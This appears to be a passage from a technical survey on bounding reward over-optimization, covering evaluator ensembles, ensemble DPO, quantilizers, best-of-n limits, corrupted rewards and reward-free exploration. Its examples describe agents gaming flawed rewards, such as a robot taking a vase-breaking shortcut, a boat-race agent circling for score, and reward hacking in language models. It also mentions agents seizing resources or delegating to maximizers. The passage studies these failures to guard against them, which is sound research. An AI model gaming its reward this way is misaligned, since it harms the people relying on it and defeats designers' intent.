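Designers need information from outside the panel, such as a checkable answer or another judge they trust. An outside judge also makes errors, though. If designers subtract its score as a stand-in for true quality, its noise appears in every panel member's measured error and looks exactly like a shared mistake. The paper proposes using two outside judges and comparing the errors measured against each. If the judges' errors are independent, their noise cancels on average. In a simulation where the true variance of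 the panel's mean error was 0.625, using one noisy outside judge gave an estimate of 1.626, while using two gave 0.623. Real judges may not be so independent. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers.

### Searching through K answers

An error matters more when a program searches for high scores. Suppose it generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest of the *K* errors. If each mean error has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance *v*, then for any *t* > 0 the expected largest error is at most (ln *K*)/*t* + *tv*/2. The best choice of *t* gives

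$$\mathbb E[\text{overstatement}]\;\le\;\bar b+\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where *b̄* is the panel's average constant for the prompt. The constant doesn't affect which answer wins. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the *K* answers, is at most twice the square-root term, because the winner's error has to exceed the best answer's error by at least the quality lost.

For Gaussian errors with σ = 1 and no constant, the bound on overstatement is as follows.

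| Panel | Effective size | 32 answers | 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Ten judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| Ten independent judges | 10 | 0.83 | 1.18 |

The bound grows slowly with *K*, as the square root of ln *K*, but it also depends on the tails of the errors, which a measured variance doesn't determine. Suppose every judge overrates the same one answer in a thousand by 10 points and scores the rest correctly. The variance of the mean error is only 0.1, so the formula would predict an overstatement of at most 1.18 among 1,024 answers. But there is a 64 percent chance that those answers include an overrated one, and the expected largest error is about 6.4. *Evaluator Ensembles* states this limitation, and extends the bound to a search that learns from earlier scores only if the bound's assumptions about the errors still hold after the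 search has adapted.

The paper also audits real reward models. Panels of four, drawn from three model families, had an effective size of about 1.5. When choosing among 32 answers from two small language models, a single judge overstated quality by 1.19 and 1.27, while a panel overstated it by 0.80 and 0.69. The loss of true quality fell less, from 1.80 with a single judge to 1.62 with a panel for the first model, and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. Each result came from one particular panel, so part of the difference may come from which judges were in it.

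A second audit avoids this by testing all 31 combinations of five judges on grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. With 32 answers per problem, selecting by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time. Selecting by the minimum score gave 10.8 percent, and using the single judge that had looked best beforehand gave 7.5 percent. Perfect selection would have given 36.7 percent. None of the six methods tested was clearly better than the plain mean. Compared with the average single judge, the panel of five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems per try, so these results may not carry over to a stronger one.

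The same work includes a certificate that needs only bounded scores and suitable outside judges, not Gaussian-like tails. On the mathematics problems, it was valid but useless. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for statistical error was about 0.61, while a typical variance estimate was 0.017, so every bound was as wide as the score range permitted. A useful bound would have required roughly 100,000 pairs.

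### Separate data for each member

In one recent method, a modest ensemble is provably pessimistic enough. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, work with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They divide the comparisons into *L* equal parts and train one policy on each. They then rescale the policies' probabilities, and the final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest of its *L* rescaled values. An answer that any one policy makes very unlikely therefore stays unlikely.

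With |𝒳| possible prompts and |𝒜| possible answers, their theorem requires

$$L=\left\lceil\tfrac72\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}\right\rceil .$$

The resulting policy then competes with any policy that the data cover well, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 prompts, ten answers and δ = 0.05, *L* is 43. *L* grows only logarithmically because the members learn from separate data. The formula gives the same number as if each member independently had about a 25 percent chance of not overestimating a given comparison, which makes it very unlikely that all of them overestimate it. Five models that share their data are not independent in this way.

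The theorem assumes that prompts and answers come from finite lists and that the method learns about each pair of prompt and answer separately. Real language models generalize between answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared errors in that generalization. The number of comparisons needed grows with the size of the lists and exponentially with the range of the true reward.

In experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, performance fell during training with the ordinary method, but ensembles of two or three members were enough to prevent this. For two of the three models, larger ensembles did worse because each member had less data. The best combined policies beat the original model in 76.1 percent of comparisons for Llama and 87.2 percent for Mistral. The stronger of two rival methods did so in 70.7 and 82.8 percent, respectively. To save time, the experiments combined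 the policies one token at a time, which only approximates the procedure in the theorem.

Barla and colleagues also assume that the recorded choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward. If raters choose lists because lists look thorough, the reward in that formula includes a bonus for lists, and models trained on each of the *L* parts of the data learn the same bonus.

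## Guarantees that sample actions or experience instead of reward functions

If every reward model in an ensemble overrates the same answers, no way of combining their scores will reveal the error. Designers can instead limit how much more often the system gives any answer than it would have without the scores. This works even if nobody knows which answers the models overrate.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

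Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind in 2015 and named it the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designers supply a utility function and a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

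Let *b*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base, and let *c*(*a*) be a hidden cost that the utility function misses. The quantilizer π_*q* discards some actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by *q*, so it never gives an action a probability above *b*(*a*)/*q*. If *c* is never negative, then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a b(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_b[c].$$

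This holds for every non-negative cost function, although the agent uses only its one utility function. The cost can be the amount by which the utility function overstates any given true reward. In the terms used earlier, the "for all" is outer.

Suppose the parcel robot's base distribution comes from people who take the corridor 90 percent of the time, wait 9 percent, and take the shortcut 1 percent. The robot ranks these plans by the function its designers wrote, which puts the shortcut first.

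| *q* | Corridor | Shortcut | Value as written | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 7.38 | 7.20 |
| 0.91 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 8.11 | 7.91 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 8.12 | 7.76 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 8.19 | 6.39 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 9 | −9 |

The written function overstates the shortcut's value by 18, an average of 0.18 under the base. At *q* = 0.1 the average is 1.8, exactly ten times as much. The bound is tight here because all of the overstatement is on the action that the robot ranks first.

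No strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. The post *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's argument. If a strategy makes some action *t* times as likely as the base does, all the hidden cost might lie on that action, and the expected cost would then be *t* times the base's. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/*q* times the base's, a strategy must therefore make no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does, and the quantilizer has the highest expected utility under that cap. The usual penalty for drifting from a language model's original behaviour allows much larger ratios, such as the factor of 22,000 in the earlier example.

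### The finite version keeps the whole bound

An agent usually has too many possible actions to rank them all. It can instead draw *N* actions independently from the base, rank those, and pick one uniformly from the best *m*. Once the draws *a*₁, …, *a*_*N* are fixed, each has a chance of at most 1/*m* of being the one picked. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[c(\text{picked})]=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Pr(i\text{ picked}\mid\text{draws})\,c(a_i)\Bigr]\;\le\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E[c(a_i)]=\frac Nm\,\mathbb E_b[c].$$

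With *m* = *qN* the factor is again 1/*q*. The bound involves no confidence level or allowance for sampling error, and it holds for ten draws as well as for ten million. It also holds however bad the ranking is, because the proof doesn't use the ranking. When designers used sampled reward functions to choose a policy, they had to correct for having fitted the policy to the sample. No such correction is needed here, because the draws are used only as options, not as evidence about which options are safe.

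Taking the single best draw (*m* = 1) gives best-of-*n*, a common way to pick a language model's answer with a reward model. No answer becomes more than *n* times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model does something harmful once in a million tries, best-of-*n* does it at most *n* times in a million, even if the scoring function gives that harm the highest score.

| Draws | Picks from | Largest factor | Chance of the harm |
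|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | the best one | 1,000 | at most 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | the best 10 | 100 | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | the best one | 1,000,000 | no useful limit (actually 63%) |
| 1,000,000 | the best 10,000 | 100 | at most 1 in 10,000 |

Sampling makes the procedure slightly less useful than an exact quantilizer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study the same procedure as a remedy for reward hacking in language models. They compare its pick with a fresh answer from the base, using the same score that ranked the samples, and prove that its win rate is within 1/*N* of the exact quantilizer's. With 1,000 draws and a choice among the best ten, the sampled procedure wins 99.45 percent of the time and the exact quantilizer 99.5 percent. The two procedures differ more than those figures suggest, since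 about one of the sampled procedure's picks in eight comes from outside the true top 1 percent. Sriraman and Block also put the total difference between the two distributions at no more than 1/*N*, which seems to be a mistake, but the win-rate bound holds either way.

### Best-of-*n* with a faulty score

The bound also limits how much reward-model errors can grow under best-of-*n*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its mean squared error on answers from the base model. A squared error is never negative, so the bound applies, and best-of-*n* can multiply the average squared error by at most *n*. The typical error, which is the square root of that average, therefore grows by a factor of at most √*n*. A typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could reach 0.5 with 100 answers and 1 with 400. The logarithmic bound for ensembles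 grows more slowly, but it requires assumptions about how often large errors occur.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-*n* does get worse once *n* is too large, and that every method has a limit. If π\* is a policy we would like to match and *C* is the average of π\*(*y*)/*b*(*y*) over its own answers *y*, then for some rewards consistent with a mean squared error of ε², any method falls short of such a policy by at least

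$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

They also give a more cautious selection method that reaches the best possible guarantee and doesn't get worse as *n* grows. On grade-school math problems, accuracy under best-of-*n* rose and then fell, while accuracy under their method levelled off.

This does not show in the reward model's score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the highest-scoring of *n* answers outscores a newly sampled one with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), even while the loss of true reward can grow like √*n*. With a thousand answers, the win rate is 99.9 percent, however poor the reward model is.

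Sriraman and Block defend best-of-*n* by arguing that developers mostly care about how often its answers win under the true reward. With a well-chosen *n*, it is optimal by that measure up to a logarithmic factor. Picking from the top 1/*M* of the draws does about as well, and its guarantee doesn't worsen with more draws. But a win rate, like a violation probability, counts a catastrophic answer as one loss. Sriraman and Block point out that errors on a small set of unlikely answers hardly change the win rate. Those errors could matter most for safety, so the bound on expected cost seems better to rely on in that case.

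A softer rule is to pick among the *n* draws at random, weighting an answer with score *r* by e^(λ*r*). According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), this approaches ordinary best-of-*n* as λ grows. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no draw's weight is more than e^λ times another's. However many draws there are, the rule therefore makes no answer more than e^λ times as likely as it is in a single draw, or about 7.4 times when λ = 2. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that the soft rule does better than best-of-*n* under some conditions when the reward model is open to overoptimization.

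### What the base distribution has to supply

These guarantees require trust in the base distribution instead of the reward function. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But the overview also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from, how to estimate its average error, and what risk to accept. It warns that lowering *q* may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once. The table shows this for the parcel robot, whose written value rises each time *q* is lowered, while its true value drops from 6.39 to −9 at the last step.

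The guarantee gives little protection against a harm that is already likely under the base. If people break the vase 5 percent of the time, best-of-20 allows the robot to break it as often as 64 percent of the time. The base can also favour a harm simply because there are many ways to cause it. Turner proves that quantilizers with a uniform base over outcomes tend towards larger sets of options, as optimal agents do. He conjectures that this extends to any base under which every outcome in the larger set is at least as likely as every outcome in the smaller one. A base built from human behaviour is meant to avoid this, because people rarely seize control of resources even though there are many ways to do it.

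The guarantee also requires every hidden effect to be a cost. Suppose the robot sometimes notices a gas leak while waiting, a benefit its utility function ignores. The people in the example wait 9 percent of the time, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.91 never waits, so it loses that benefit. More generally, the base might look harmless on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden costs, and a quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the costs. The post on when to use quantilization concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base keeps a guarantee. It also finds that imitation is best when selecting more strongly for utility raises it too slowly to make up for the growing risk.

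The bound applies to each decision, so expected harm adds up over repeated decisions. A chatbot that answers a million prompts a day with best-of-1,000 could commit the one-in-a-million harm up to a thousand times a day, compared with about once a day under the base. The problem gets worse if a harm takes several steps. If it takes three unusual steps in a row, each with a 1 percent chance under the base, the base completes the sequence once in a million tries, but an agent that quantilizes each step with *q* = 0.01 may complete it every time.

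If the agent instead quantilizes whole plans with *q* = 0.01, the chance stays below 1 in 10,000. But good long plans may be rare in the base distribution, so the agent has to draw many to find one. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A later post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, handles many-step decisions by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward function. This setting generalizes repeated games with independent costs. The post's algorithm finds the policy in polynomial time, so computation isn't the main obstacle in a known environment.

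*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer when it improves itself or creates a new agent. In response to a related worry, MIRI says a quantilizer is unlikely to hand decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution gives this bizarre action a low probability. This follows from the bound only if the designers can recognize bizarre ways of delegating and the agent doesn't make too many decisions.

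### Random choice among corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues, who proved that no agent can do well against every possible corruption of its rewards, used the same idea once they had limited the corruption. Their agent visits every state, then picks one uniformly from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose at most *k* of the |𝒮| states are corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of states have a reward of δ or more. In the worst case all the corrupt states pass the threshold and are truly worth 0, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

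$$\delta\left(1-\frac{k}{(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|}\right).$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(*k*/|𝒮|), which makes this (1 − √(*k*/|𝒮|))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step, while the Bayesian agents mentioned earlier can lose nearly 1.

How well a randomizing agent does can depend on whether it randomizes over actions or states. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice between a good state, worth slightly less than 1, and a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1. Only one action leads to the good state, and many lead to the corrupt one. An agent that randomizes its actions almost always ends up in the corrupt state, but one that picks between the two states at random reaches the good one half the time. A uniform distribution over actions is therefore an unreliable base to sample from.

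The experiment used a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard Q-learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.009 per step, while quantilizing agents with different thresholds averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied a lot between runs, as expected from an agent that picks a tile at random and stays on it.

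For the boat race, Everitt and colleagues speculate that an agent could give up the extra 20 percent of score it gets from going in circles and choose among many ways of winning. Their general method, for environments where the agent can't stay in one good state, requires estimating the value of every stationary policy. They present this method only as theory.

### Experience that serves any later reward

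An agent can also sample its environment before anyone gives it a reward function. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, have an agent first explore for a number of episodes without any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy from the recorded data alone. With *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, their method needs at most on the order of

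$$\frac{H^{5}S^{2}A\,\iota}{\varepsilon^{2}}+\frac{H^{7}S^{4}A\,\iota^{3}}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, where ι is a logarithmic factor. With high probability, one data set then gives policies within ε of optimal for any number of reward functions with values between 0 and 1, even if someone chooses them after seeing earlier results.

The data are about transitions because rewards don't affect what happens next. A policy's value is its expected visits **f** multiplied by the rewards **r**, and only the transitions determine **f**. If the agent's estimate of those visits is **f̂**, then for every reward function in the range

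$$\bigl|\hat{\mathbf f}\cdot\mathbf r-\mathbf f\cdot\mathbf r\bigr|\;\le\;\sum_{s}\bigl|\hat f_s-f_s\bigr|.$$

Suppose the right side is at most ε/2 for every policy. The agent picks the policy that looks best in its estimated model. It may have underrated the truly best policy by up to ε/2 and overrated its own choice by up to ε/2, so it loses at most ε. The full proof needs less data than this argument does. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) targets this kind of accuracy directly, with an algorithm that explores to reduce the error in the value of any policy under any reward function.

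Jin and colleagues use a finite list of reward functions to explore. For each of *S* states and each of *H* steps, a learner trains on a function that gives 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, which makes *SH* functions. The agent then follows the resulting policies at random and records what happens. If there are *A* actions, then for every state that is not too hard to reach, no policy takes any action there more than 2*SAH* times as often as the agent did while collecting data. This cap is of the same kind as the quantilizer's, and it means that no later policy can depend heavily on something the data hardly cover. The short list is enough because it is used only to get the agent to every state.

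Jin and colleagues show that preparing for every reward function takes about *S* times as many episodes as learning for one known function. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that when transition probabilities can change from step to step, any method needs at least on the order of *H*³*S*²*A*/ε² episodes to do this. If the designers can list the candidate rewards in advance, and the list's length is polynomial in *S*, *A* and *H*, the leading term falls to *H*³*SA*/ε². In a room with a hundred states, covering every reward function therefore takes roughly a hundred times as much data as covering such a list, which is modest compared with the exponential requirements in earlier sections.

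The method has to explore every state that some policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, though. The parcel robot must take the shortcut to learn where it leads, and the theory assumes that each episode starts in a fresh room with a whole vase. Ignoring the states that are harder to reach does little harm when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but if one state is a thousand times worse than anything else, the designers have to rescale the rewards and choose a much smaller ε. The data support planning for the reward function that ignores broken vases just as well as for the one that penalizes them.

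Large environments need further assumptions. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes an agent that explores with a reward it generates itself, in environments whose behaviour is linear in *d* known features. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes exploration as initial work that can be reused for arbitrarily many rewards, reports that the number of episodes needed in such environments is polynomial in *d* and *H*. It describes the extension to more flexible, kernel-based models as not fully resolved.

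Zero-shot reinforcement learning has the same aim but uses neural networks. After training, a network receives a new reward function, or examples of its values, and produces a policy without further learning. Some methods train the network on randomly generated reward functions, so they again depend on a sample of reward functions. If none of those functions distinguishes a whole vase from a broken one, the parcel robot may still take the shortcut, even when a planner using the same recorded data could avoid it.
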